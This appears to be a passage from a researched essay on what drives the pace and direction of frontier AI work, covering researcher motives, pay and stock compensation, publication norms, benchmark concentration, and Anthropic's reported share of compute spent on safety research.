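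This matters for the three explanations of the pace of AI. Curiosity doesn't fit neatly under either aims or incentives. A curious researcher might not believe the company's mission and might not be chasing money either, and would go on working if both changed. If curiosity is common, it would also affect direction, because problems that give quick, clear feedback are more satisfying than problems of governance. (Nathan and Hyams make a similar point about why scientists' curiosity stays within science.)

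The second theme was incentives, and interviewees explained their fields mainly in terms of money. Several said that technical work pays best and so attracts the best problem-solvers. One described technically skilled people who moved to Washington because they were interested in policy, then returned to California for the salary. Incentives can also favour caution. A company that sells DNA to order would be ruined if somebody traced a deadly virus to it, so it has a selfish reason to screen customers. Many of these companies belong to a voluntary screening consortium that covers about 80% of orders.

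The remaining themes are self-governance, and norms and persuasion. One interviewee said that self-governance was the only kind of AI governance that seemed to be happening. The technology scholar David Collingridge argued in 1980 that by the time a technology's harms are visible, it can be too late to change course, so people at the early stages have more power than they realise. Nathan and Hyams found that researchers with this early power tended to ignore it, while those who cared about governance often focused on fields other than their own. Moral arguments persuaded a few people. Some interviewees said that effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good, kept researchers interested in governance.

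The interviewers also saw that their method was limited by how well people understand their own motives. A senior biologist insisted that he had reformed his field by finding arrangements that suited everyone, without trying to convince anybody. When the interviewer suggested that he must once have been convinced himself, he agreed, laughed, and said he understood other people's minds better than his own.

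For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed people closer to the frontier. They spoke to 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier labs, four had left one, nine were academics, and five came from nonprofits or elsewhere in industry. They found seven participants through papers on self-improving AI, eight through conference workshops, and ten through recommendations and personal contacts. Field read the transcripts to develop the categories for analyzing them. To count how many participants held each position, they had Claude, which is made by one of the companies under discussion, read one anonymous transcript at a time and classify the participant's position, with "unsure" as an option.

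Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They must include at least two of the seven lab employees, and probably more, since academics were generally more sceptical of explosive growth. These employees worked for companies that were moving towards the automation they feared. It would have been very useful to hear their reasons for working there, but the interviews were about how automation would unfold, what companies would do and how governments should respond.

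The interviews give a good account of how insiders see their employers' incentives. Of the 20 participants with a clear view on whether labs would release AI that can do AI research, ten expected labs to keep it to themselves, four expected a public release and six thought it would depend on things like the company. The paper's abstract gives a higher count, saying that 17 of 25 expected such systems to be increasingly reserved for internal use, so the total seems to depend on how mixed answers are classified. In 12 transcripts the reason given for secrecy was that a release would help competitors, and in ten it was that compute is too scarce to use on customers. But financial pressure to release also came up in ten transcripts. One start-up founder said that many researchers think mainly about superintelligence, while the labs "need to raise another $20 billion every year".

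Insiders consider two incentives strong, and these favour opposite decisions. Anyone who explains a lab's behaviour by its incentives has to say in advance which one will have more influence, because otherwise the explanation will fit any outcome.

### Documents and inside access

Documents written at the time don't depend on people's memories. The emails from Musk's lawsuit show what OpenAI's founders told each other, which no interview in 2026 could recover. But the litigants selected those emails, and only companies that end up in court have to hand over such records. Executives who have seen Brockman's journal read out at a trial will presumably write less candidly from now on.

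A random sample of internal records would be much better evidence than a litigant's selection, and at least one lab has shown that it can sample its own records. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic sampled work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 to measure how much of its model development AI was doing. From these it listed about 15,000 tasks in 542 categories. A similar sample could show what share of staff time goes to each capability, or what reasons people gave for choosing one project over another.

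METR's study of acceleration at Anthropic comes closest to outside research of this kind. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks on performance data, staffing figures and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. Even so, the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. Anthropic could redact evidence, but METR could disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them. These terms are reasonable for a study of pace but would be a bigger problem for a study of motives, because the company would decide which evidence about its own reasons the public sees.

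### Why the answers may mislead

People tend to give answers that make them look good, and researchers who know that AI worries the public have a reason to sound worried too. In Nathan and Hyams's interviews, participants repeatedly described their colleagues as uninterested in governance and themselves as exceptions. Nathan and Hyams leave open whether scientists care more than they admit to one another or the study happened to reach the few who care.

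One common remedy is to ask people about their colleagues, since they have less reason to flatter anyone else. But this has a bias of its own. The psychologist Chip Heath found in 1999 that employees overestimated how much their co-workers cared about pay and other outside rewards, compared with what the co-workers said themselves. If AI researchers make the same mistake, interviews will overstate the power of incentives whenever the talk turns to other people. (Heath's employees may have been flattering themselves, of course, in which case their colleagues understood them rather well.)

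Self-selection is a more serious problem for the counts. Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 people, and 157 did not take part. The share of invitees who hold the majority's worry about automated AI research could be anywhere from 11%, if none of those 157 share it, to 97%, if all of them do. The true share is surely well inside those limits, but it can't be determined from the study. People who have published on self-improving AI are also likely to find the subject important. Field and colleagues sought a diversity of perspectives, and the sample works well for showing which arguments exist among insiders, but not how common they are. In the 2025 survey, most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, to which Field belonged.

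Some people can't speak freely. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Altman said he was embarrassed, and OpenAI dropped the terms. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, had refused to sign even though he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. His refusal is better evidence of his motives than any interview could be, but very few people face such a choice in public. Those who still work at a lab have to think about promotions, and in a small field a few details can identify an anonymous speaker. Field, Douglas and Krueger let participants check their quotes before publication, which probably made people more willing to talk but also let them soften what they had said.

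Motivated reasoning is the hardest problem because it affects people who are telling the truth as they see it. A person who wants a conclusion to be true looks for reasons to believe it, finds some, and then sincerely believes it. In a 1995 experiment by Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues, pairs of students received identical evidence about a motorcycle accident and bargained over damages, one as the injured man and the other as the driver. When the students learned their roles before reading the evidence, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they learned them afterwards. Knowing their role seems to have changed how they interpreted the evidence.

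A researcher who joins a lab and later reads about AI risk is in the position of the students who already knew their role. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has said that something like this kept him from taking the risks seriously for years. It can affect companies too. Thompson (2026) argues in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it license to favour its business aggressively. That is plausible, but a company would also favour its business if it were right that its commercial success makes AI safer, so the behaviour alone doesn't show self-deception.

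Researchers could survey doctoral students in machine learning before they look for jobs, and again two years later, when some work at frontier labs and others at universities. If the future lab employees already held different views at the start, selection explains the gap between the groups. If the two groups began alike and then drifted apart, the job probably changed their minds, either through what they learned or through self-interest. Surveys like Anthropic's, conducted only once and after people have been hired, can't distinguish selection from the effects of the job.

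### A worked case: what Anthropic does with its compute

Given these problems with what people say, another approach is to look at how they use their resources. A revealed priority is what a person or company appears to value, inferred from how it uses money, time or computing power. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, gives a rare example. According to IT之家's report, about 6% of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development from July 13 to July 20, 2026 went to safety research. The safety share was about 12% within the part of this work that AI systems carried out.

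For every unit of research compute that went to safety, nearly 16 went to everything else. At first sight, this looks bad for a company whose founders gave safety as their main reason for starting it. Anthropic says the estimate is conservative because it leaves out work that improves both safety and capability, as well as the compute used to run safety classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous uses. It also says safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model. The 12% figure for work done by AI agents is consistent with this, since that total presumably includes fewer giant training runs.

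A simple model shows how much the last point matters. Suppose a lab puts a weight *w* on safety progress and 1 − *w* on capability progress, and that each kind of progress depends on labour and compute in the way that Tadepalli's formula assumes for software progress. Let *a* be the exponent on compute, which measures how much extra compute helps, with one value for safety research and another for capability research. If the lab divides its compute so as to get the most of what it values, the share that goes to safety is

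$$s = \frac{w\,a_{\text{safety}}}{w\,a_{\text{safety}} + (1-w)\,a_{\text{capability}}}$$

If compute helps safety and capability research equally, a lab that devotes 6% of its compute to safety gives safety a weight of 6%. If the exponent for safety is a fifth as large as the one for capabilities, the same 6% share implies a weight of 24%, and if it is a tenth as large, 39%. No outsider knows the true ratio, and it may differ a lot between kinds of safety work. Treating a lab's compute share as its weight on safety could therefore give an estimate that is wrong by a factor of six.

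Safety research gets a small share of Anthropic's research and development spending, but the absolute amount may be large. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. If research and development took between a third and two thirds of that quarter's spending, safety's 6% share of it comes to between $200 million and $400 million. Safety research may therefore have used almost as much in three months as the whole company did in 2023. That is encouraging if safety is a fixed list of problems, but if the problems grow with the models, the small share matters more than the amount.

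The figures also cover only one week. A large training run that week would lower the safety share, and a pause between runs would raise it. Now that the number is public, managers have a reason to label borderline projects as safety. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes Anthropic's view that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. An inspector can verify the total by counting chips and measuring electricity, but has to read code and interview staff to find out whether an experiment was meant to make a model safer or better at programming. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators that sort of access.

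Comparison with other labs would help most, because the aims explanation predicts that labs with different founding aims will spend differently. Outsiders can't yet make that comparison. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers use and divides it into research, training and inference (running finished models), but it doesn't list safety research separately. A lab that publishes a figure of 6% invites criticism that rivals avoid by publishing nothing, so it would be a mistake to assume that those rivals do better.

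Data on how often safety researchers request compute and don't get it would be more informative. The 6% figure is weak evidence about priorities if these researchers already have as much compute as they can use, but strong evidence if they wait in a queue while a capability experiment runs.

Changes over time could also help separate aims from incentives. Anthropic expects its numbers to shift if labs agree to slow down together, but that shift could come from either, because an agreement would remove much of the penalty for slowing. A rise in the safety share while rivals were still racing would be better evidence that the company's stated goals affect what it does.

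## How do pay, publication and prestige affect the speed of the work?

A lab's managers divide up its compute, but researchers choose where to work and how hard. They had reasons to hurry long before AI companies offered them shares.

### Credit goes to whoever is first

The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1957 that scientists work largely for recognition. They publish their results in exchange for credit, and by custom almost all of it goes to whoever publishes first. *The reward system of science*, a 2017 article on his theory, quotes his description of "an elaborate system for allocating rewards" to scientists who live up to shared norms. One of those norms is that findings belong to everybody, so a scientist who keeps a discovery secret gets no credit for it. Merton's *Behavior patterns of scientists* (1968) drew attention to the race to be first in James Watson's memoir about the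 structure of DNA. Watson watched a leading rival closely and openly wanted a Nobel Prize, ambitions a scientist can have even on a modest salary.

A little arithmetic shows why this favours speed. Suppose a rival has a chance *h* of publishing first in any given month, and the runner-up gets nothing. A researcher who spends *m* more months checking a result can expect to keep a fraction

$$e^{-hm}$$

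of the credit. If *h* is 5%, three months of checking cost 14% of the expected credit, which is a lot to pay for catching an error that a reader might never notice.

The real penalty for coming second seems to be smaller. The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied structural biology, where researchers deposit their results in a shared database, so outsiders can see who was close behind. Teams that lost a race got about 20% fewer citations, which would cut the penalty for the three months from 14% to about 3%. The scientists they surveyed thought losing was much worse, and people act on what they believe. In a second study, Hill and Stein found that scientists finished the most promising projects faster but less well. The pattern was weaker among groups whose funding depended less on winning credit. This is some of the best evidence that rewards change how fast scientists work, because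 it compares groups that did similar work under different rewards.

Defenders of the priority rule say it also spreads researchers sensibly across projects, because a crowded project offers each newcomer a smaller chance of being first, so some go elsewhere. *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery* (Rubin and Schneider, 2021) sets out and questions this argument. The rule has this effect only if researchers know what their rivals are doing, and at frontier labs they often don't.

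### What scientists give up in order to publish

The economist Scott Stern put a price on the freedom to publish in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004). Comparing salaries across firms would not have worked, because firms that allow publication may also hire better scientists, who can command more pay anywhere. Stern instead surveyed biologists finishing postdoctoral posts, many of whom had several job offers, and compared the offers that each person had received. In simplified form, he estimated

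$$\log(\text{salary}_{ij}) = \alpha_i + \beta \times \text{publish}_{ij} + \text{error}$$

where publish is 1 if employer *j* would let scientist *i* publish and 0 otherwise, and α is what that scientist could earn in general. The coefficient β is then the price of publishing. Offers that allowed it were about 25% lower. When Stern left out α and compared offers across different people, the discount disappeared.

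*Scientific workforce*, a set of lecture slides (Williams, 2015), describes two effects that could move β in opposite directions. Scientists who enjoy publishing will accept less pay for jobs that allow it, which lowers β. But firms may also become more productive by taking part in open science and may share the gains with their staff, which raises β. Stern's result is negative, so the first effect was larger among the biologists he studied. His sample was small, though. An employer that allows publication may also offer other freedoms, so the 25% is probably the pay scientists give up for all of these freedoms together, not just for publishing.

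*The Price of Silence*, a later survey of 1,400 junior life scientists, found that the pay they would want in return for giving up publishing varied widely. Some would give it up for nothing. Scientists who valued papers mainly for helping them get their next job wanted less than those who wanted to advance knowledge, and more able and better-trained scientists wanted more.

AI used to be an unusually open field, where a paper posted online could establish priority within a day. In 2023 OpenAI declined to publish the size, training data or training method of GPT-4. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun delaying strategically important papers by six months. Besides competition, concern about dangerous information was a reason for secrecy. While OpenAI still encouraged its staff to share their research, Dario Amodei was already pushing for reviews of dangerous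 information and making much of his team's code private, according to Z Finance's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a translation of a report by The Information.

The best-paid jobs in AI often forbid publication, as we would expect from Stern's result, but their pay premium is far too large for that result to explain. By his estimate, a scientist earning $200,000 in a job that allowed publishing would want about $267,000 in one that didn't. Frontier labs pay many times that. They may also offer prestige that doesn't depend on papers. A researcher known for working on a famous model hardly needs a publication list to get the next job, and the best-known researchers can promote their work on social media.

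### What the labs pay

OpenAI's stock awards averaged $1.5 million for each of its roughly 4,000 employees in 2025, according to Wall Street Journal figures reported in Fortune (2026). The awards came to 46% of the company's revenue. The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee* compares this with 15% at Google and 6% at Facebook, and puts the average award at about 34 times what major technology companies typically gave before going public.

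Anthropic's employees held about $232 billion in shares and options when the company listed in November 2026, an average of $44 million each, as Fore (2026) calculated in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million*. The average is misleading because early employees hold so much of the total. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, cites an estimate that up to 2,800 of the 5,300 employees had more than $10 million, which would mean the median employee had roughly $10 million. Employees' options let them buy shares at an average of $2.91, against a listing price of $83, so most of this wealth came from growth in the company's value after it granted the options, which someone who joined in 2021 could not have counted on.

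In 2025 Meta reportedly offered a few researchers signing bonuses of up to $100 million. According to *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, a 2026 commentary by 宁明亮Seerning on the Chinese site Huxiu, Altman and Anthropic's co-founder Ben Mann both said the offers were real, but a Meta spokesman denied that anyone had received a bonus of that size and said the number combined several kinds of pay. In China the top packages reach 20 million yuan a year, or about $2.8 million, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026).

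With offers this large, researchers change employers often. Within one week, Noam Shazeer, a leader of Google's Gemini models, left for OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper left Google for Anthropic (Southern, 2026, *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic*). Luke Metz went from Thinking Machines to OpenAI and then to Meta, all in 2026 (Fried, 2026, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*). Nearly 70 specialists left ByteDance's main model team in a year, and about 30 of them joined Tencent.

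Universities have been losing people for longer. According to Stanford's AI Index, new AI PhDs in North America went to industry and academia in about equal numbers in 2011, but by 2022 about 71% went to industry and 20% to academia. Companies now hire senior professors as well. 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026) lists Jelani Nelson, who chaired computer science at Berkeley, and the economists Chad Jones of Stanford and Anton Korinek of Virginia among Anthropic's recent hires, although Jones joined while on leave.

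### Does all this make AI progress faster?

A researcher who moves from a university to a frontier lab gets far more compute. In Tadepalli's formula for software progress, the contribution of each additional researcher is proportional to compute per researcher to the power 0.45. If a lab has 100 times as much compute per researcher as a university, the same person adds about eight times as much there. The figure of 100 is illustrative, but the real gap is surely large. Drawing researchers to labs with more compute is probably the clearest way high pay speeds up the work. It can also slow later progress, because professors who leave stop training students.

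By the same reasoning, moves between rival labs have a much smaller effect on the field's overall pace. If two labs have similar compute per person, one gains about what the other loses. 宁明亮Seerning argues that employers base their offers on how much they would lose if a competitor hired the person, so a huge salary doesn't show that the move adds much to the field as a whole. Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785.

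But people who change jobs take knowledge with them. Chinese researchers call this knowledge the "recipe": the data mixture, the model size and the tricks that made training work. 智能涌现's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* describes how Zhou Chang, who had run multimodal training at Alibaba, joined ByteDance in 2024 and quickly helped it make a breakthrough that became the basis of its Seedance video model. Some candidates reveal their team's methods during job interviews, so a lab can learn from people it never hires. The recipe also includes failed experiments. A recruit who knows what didn't work can save a lab months, as well as the expense of repeating experiments that can each cost tens of millions of yuan at full scale.

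Secrecy slows the work. Labs that hide their results repeat one another's mistakes, and academics can't build on methods they have never seen. Google published the transformer in 2017, and every frontier lab has used it since. If Google had kept it private, other teams would probably have found something similar, but later. Hiring researchers away from rivals spreads some of what labs keep secret, but only to companies that can afford the salaries. This helps labs just behind the leader catch up, but does less for the field as a whole than publishing did.

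Constant hiring also disrupts teams, although one popular statistic, median tenure, exaggerates this. The median Anthropic researcher has been there for only 0.8 years, but the company's research staff grew by about 150% in a year. At least 60% of them must therefore be new, and the median would be under a year even if nobody had left. Fast growth is still disruptive, because new people need training. Meta's near-equal numbers of arrivals and departures are better evidence of disruption.

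Quartz points out that labs would all save money if they agreed to cap pay, but that a lab doing so alone would be at a disadvantage in hiring. Such an agreement would probably be illegal. Apple, Google and other companies paid $415 million in 2015 to settle claims that they had agreed not to recruit one another's engineers.

Overall, pay has probably sped up work at the frontier, mainly by moving people from places with little compute to places with a lot. Bidding between labs that already have plenty of compute probably affects which lab leads more than it affects the pace.

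### How shares make criticism expensive

Pay also affects whether researchers speak up when they think the work is going too fast. Companies usually grant shares that vest, or become the employee's property, in stages, typically over four years. In a standard plan, nothing vests in the first year. Walker (2025), in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*, reports that OpenAI dropped this waiting period to attract recruits. Quartz gives the wait as six months because OpenAI had already shortened it once. Without the wait, a new employee loses less money by leaving in protest, but still gives up any shares that haven't vested.

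The OpenAI exit agreements that Vox exposed put even vested shares at risk. Departing employees had 60 days to sign a general release in which they promised never to criticise the company or reveal that they had made this promise. OpenAI gave some people only seven days to decide. It could also exclude former employees from tender offers, the occasional sales in which a private company's staff can sell their shares, so a critic might keep the shares but be unable to sell them. OpenAI said it had never cancelled anyone's vested shares, and it released former employees from the promise. But such a threat can work without being carried out, because the people it silences don't complain in public.

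On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. They asked companies to

- stop using contracts or the threat of lost shares to prevent criticism about risks;
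- let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent organisation;
- support open criticism, as long as staff protect trade secrets;
- not punish staff who reveal confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

All four of the signatories who still worked at OpenAI were anonymous, which rather proved their point.

Contracts have improved since then. In July 2024 Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some of the company's severance agreements had contained similar promises and said it would not enforce them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to set up an anonymous reporting channel. It also gives special protection to employees who report a catastrophic danger, but only if their job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents.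 A capability researcher who noticed something alarming might have to rely on older, more general laws. US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a broader federal bill in May 2025.

No law removes employees' financial reason to stay quiet. If an employee's warning lowered Anthropic's share price by 10%, the average colleague would lose about $4 million on paper. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their shares on the first day and another 35% after the company reports its 2026 results, so for a while most of their wealth depends on the price staying high. Once they have sold, their wealth makes it easier to speak up, because a person with several million dollars in the bank can more easily risk offending an employer.

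Scarce researchers also have bargaining power. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that Greg Brockman cancelled plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some OpenAI researchers had criticised, and that employees say they helped to move the company towards supporting regulation. OpenAI says it bases its policies on what it sees in its own technology. Around the same time, it fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, which Curi takes as a sign that its tolerance of dissent has limits. High pay seems to make ordinary employees more cautious about speaking out, although the scarcity behind that pay seems to give a small elite more freedom to object.

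### Do rewards change people, or do people choose their employer?

If researchers choose labs that already share their aims, the enthusiasm of a lab's staff tells us little about how pay affects researchers. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's early staff came mostly from the AI safety community. Amodei says that many recruits chose the company because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell that to the rivals they turned down, according to *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned them down* (Fore, 2026). Some people refuse multimillion-dollar offers, and *硅谷AI抢人大战，光砸钱已经不够用了* (IT之家, 2026) suggests that the mission and the team can decide between companies that all pay well. These refusals are weaker evidence that researchers value mission over pay than they seem, because someone choosing between two very large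 offers gives up little by following a preference.

Anthropic also tries to select for motives directly. *Scoop: Anthropic candidates face blunt money question in job interviews* (Mills, 2026) reports that one applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if the company abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. But people have discussed the question online since 2025, and some candidates pay thousands of dollars for interview coaching, so a good answer may show only that the candidate prepared. Amodei has doubted whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons. His worry makes sense, since a job that pays this well attracts some people for the money and others for the mission, and an interviewer can't easily tell them apart.

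Stern's method of comparing job offers would work better than interviews. Many candidates have offers from several labs, and the difference between the offer a person accepted and the highest one they refused would show how much pay they gave up for the mission. The labs know some of these numbers but haven't published them.

Selection can't fully explain researchers' behavior, because Hill and Stein's biologists worked faster where there was more credit to win, and OpenAI's former staff stayed silent when they might have lost their shares by speaking. But rewards may have less influence on Anthropic's earliest employees than on anyone else in the industry, because those employees joined before the money was there. Hundreds of them will soon be able to sell enough shares that they never need to work again. If they keep building more capable models, the need for money won't explain it well,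 but curiosity, status and belief in the mission all still could.

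## What decides which capabilities are pursued?

Pay and prestige affect what researchers work on and how fast they work. Someone who wants to write a widely cited paper has to guess what reviewers and colleagues will admire, and the papers those people already admire are a good guide.

### What the most cited papers praise

Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, studied 100 of the most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion, and labelled more than 3,500 sentences with the qualities each sentence treated as desirable. They started with seven ethical principles and user rights, added other values as they found them, and ended with 59.

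| What the paper did | Share of the 100 papers |
|---|---|
| Praised performance | 96% |
| Praised generalization (working well on new data or tasks) | 89% |
| Praised building on past work | 88% |
| Praised quantitative evidence | 85% |
| Praised efficiency | 84% |
| Praised novelty | 77% |
| Mentioned a need in society | 32% |
| Explained, at least partly, how the work would meet that need | 15% |
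| Mentioned possible harm | 2% |

Even papers about identifying people in images or swapping faces in videos did not mention surveillance or fakes. Of the papers that praised efficiency, only 15% described needing few resources as a benefit, and many presented efficiency as a way to train bigger models.

Pairs of readers independently labelled 40% of the papers. They agreed only moderately on which values a paper contained (0.45, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement was higher on social need (0.60) and highest on harm (0.79), so the finding about harm is probably the most reliable.

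These results are much better evidence of what the field rewarded than of what its members wanted. Authors write to satisfy reviewers, and a researcher who hoped to cure cancer would have gained little by saying so in a paper about faster training. Some of the papers are also so theoretical that it's hard to name a specific harm.

The 2% figure is surely out of date, because in 2020 NeurIPS began asking authors for a statement on broader impact, a practice that *AI Ethics Statements* (2021) analyses. But authors who write about harm because they have to may not care about it any more than before. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) extends the approach by labelling abstracts with software, which allows far larger samples, though Birhane and colleagues had found that automatic labelling missed subtly expressed values.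 Nobody seems to have repeated their close reading on papers from the 2020s, and a repeat would miss much of the work at frontier labs, which now publish little about their methods.

### How benchmarks attract effort

Researchers can compete on performance only if they agree how to measure it. A benchmark gives them a common measure, and *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) lists its four parts as a task, a shared dataset, a scoring rule and a public ranking. DARPA, the US military's research agency, made benchmarks the norm in AI from the late 1980s, when funders wanted a better idea of what their grants were producing.

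Machine-learning researchers made rapid progress even though they put their test data on the internet. Statisticians advise keeping test data locked away, because people who can test their methods on it as often as they like may end up fitting those methods to it. The Max Planck Institute essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning".

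But a popular benchmark draws people to whatever it happens to cover. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, examined which datasets researchers used for 133 kinds of task between 2015 and 2020. For each task they calculated a Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. If there are *n* datasets, researchers used dataset *i* a total of *x*ᵢ times, and the average is x̄, then

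$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |x_i - x_j|}{2n(n-1)\bar{x}}$$

Koch and colleagues used a Gini coefficient to measure how concentrated dataset use was within each machine learning task. The coefficient is 0 if every dataset is equally popular and 1 if everybody uses the same one. By 2020 the median task scored 0.60. For example, a task with four datasets and 20 uses would score 0.60 if one dataset had 14 of the uses and the others had two each. After adjusting for the size and age of each task, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient rose by about 0.11 over the period they studied, though less clearly in language tasks. Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all uses. Researchers also relied heavily on datasets borrowed from other tasks, and only about 7% of papers on image generation used a dataset made for it.

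Some concentration on the same tests and datasets is healthy, because researchers can't compare results from different tests and large datasets are expensive to make. Papers also reuse baselines, the older methods they compare their own methods with, which is partly good practice. *AgentExpt* (2025) found that the reuse rate for baselines has stayed above 70%.

Career incentives also affect which capabilities researchers pursue. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) links benchmarking to the field's heavy focus on ever-larger deep-learning models, which learn patterns from huge amounts of data. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) quotes Koch and Peterson's explanation that if only a record score earns a prestigious publication, the safest choice is to improve a proven method a little.

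In *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) worry about how benchmarks affect ideas that take a long time to pay off. Researchers had tried translating with neural networks by 1997, but older statistical systems that had been tuned for years kept scoring better for well over a decade. But when neural networks won the ImageNet image-recognition test in 2012, the result probably persuaded more sceptics than any argument could have. So benchmarks may hold back an unusual idea for years and then help it spread very quickly once it wins.

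Lotfi and colleagues also argue that if careers depend on scores, capability work will look more productive than safety work, even to researchers who think safety matters more. This is because a programming test has a right answer no matter who marks it, but people have to agree on what counts as "aligned" (roughly, reliably doing what people intend) before anyone can score a model on it.

### Who can afford the winning methods?

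Building ever-larger models takes money that universities don't have. In a 2023 *Science* article, summarised in MIT IDE's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson found that companies built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. They also found that, across 20 benchmarks, companies held the top score, alone or with a university, 62% of the time before 2017 and 91% of the time from 2020.

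Companies have kept their lead. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts industry's share of notable new models at over 90% and finds that the computing power behind such models has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. However, the number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada rose by 22% from 2022 to 2024, and the new graduates went into academia, according to *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), an online summary of the same report. Even so, more academics won't change the direction of frontier work much if they can't afford to run the experiments. In a *Financial Times* report excerpted in beSpacific's *Risk of ‘Industrial Capture’ Looms Over AI Revolution*, Ahmed said that many researchers his team spoke to had abandoned lines of work because they lacked the compute or engineers to compete with industry.

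In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020) identified the AI papers among 1.84 million preprints and used a statistical model to sort their abstracts into topics. They then measured how evenly the papers were spread over those topics and how different the topics were from one another. Diversity had stagnated, even though 60% of the AI papers dated from after 2018. Papers with company authors covered a narrower range of topics and were more influential. Companies specialised in deep learning that needed a lot of data and compute, and did less work on other methods, ethics and health. The smaller amount of health research is at odds with industry leaders' frequent promises of cures, although the data end in 2020 and include many companies that never made that promise.

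It's hard to know whether companies narrowed the field or simply invested in a method that was already winning, because the study only describes a pattern. Klinger and colleagues cite a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu that would explain how the pattern arose without anyone intending it. In his model, someone who keeps working on an alternative technology pays the full cost, but others get most of the benefit if the leading technology disappoints, so too few people work on alternatives.

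The bet on deep learning produced capable systems. Another approach might have been easier to inspect and control, but hardly anyone had the resources to find out.

### The commercial pull towards general agents

A company that spends billions on computers needs a product that can earn the money back. Keep the Future Human, an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, argues that this product is a replacement for workers. In his account, AI companies don't expect a person to pay thousands of dollars a year for a tool, but an employer might pay that much for an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself) that could do a whole job. The world economy is worth about $100 trillion a year. If wages make up half of that, an industry that captured 2% of wages would take in $1 trillion a year. A general system can also be sold to every industry, so its maker doesn't have to guess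 which one will pay most.

Aguirre wants to stop companies building AGI, so he has a reason to stress their least attractive motive. But OpenAI's charter defines AGI by "economically valuable work", and many companies say they want agents that can do paid jobs.

Revenue alone doesn't seem to decide the direction of capability work. If it did, we'd expect developers to start with the jobs that employers spend most on. *τ^τ-Bench* (2026) suggests that programming tests have followed economic value, moving from contest puzzles to whole software projects. But *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compared 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with the US labour market and found a poor match. Most of the effort went into computing and mathematics, which employ 7.6% of American workers. Management accounted for 1.4% of the benchmark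 examples and law for 0.3%, although 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital.

Wang and colleagues attribute the focus on programming to convenience, because researchers prefer tasks that they can describe briefly and check automatically. Tests can quickly show whether a program works, but it may take years to find out whether a manager made the right decision. Developers also need quick, automatic checks to train a model by reinforcement learning. So money probably explains why labs want agents that do paid work, and ease of checking explains much of why programming came first.

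AI companies have other reasons to start with programming, since software is useful in almost every other job and they employ many programmers themselves. Public benchmarks are also an imperfect guide to what labs train on in private. GDPval, a set of 220 tasks that OpenAI published in 2025, had the widest coverage in the study, which suggests that a company selling general agents has a reason to look beyond programming.

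### Would narrower systems cure more diseases?

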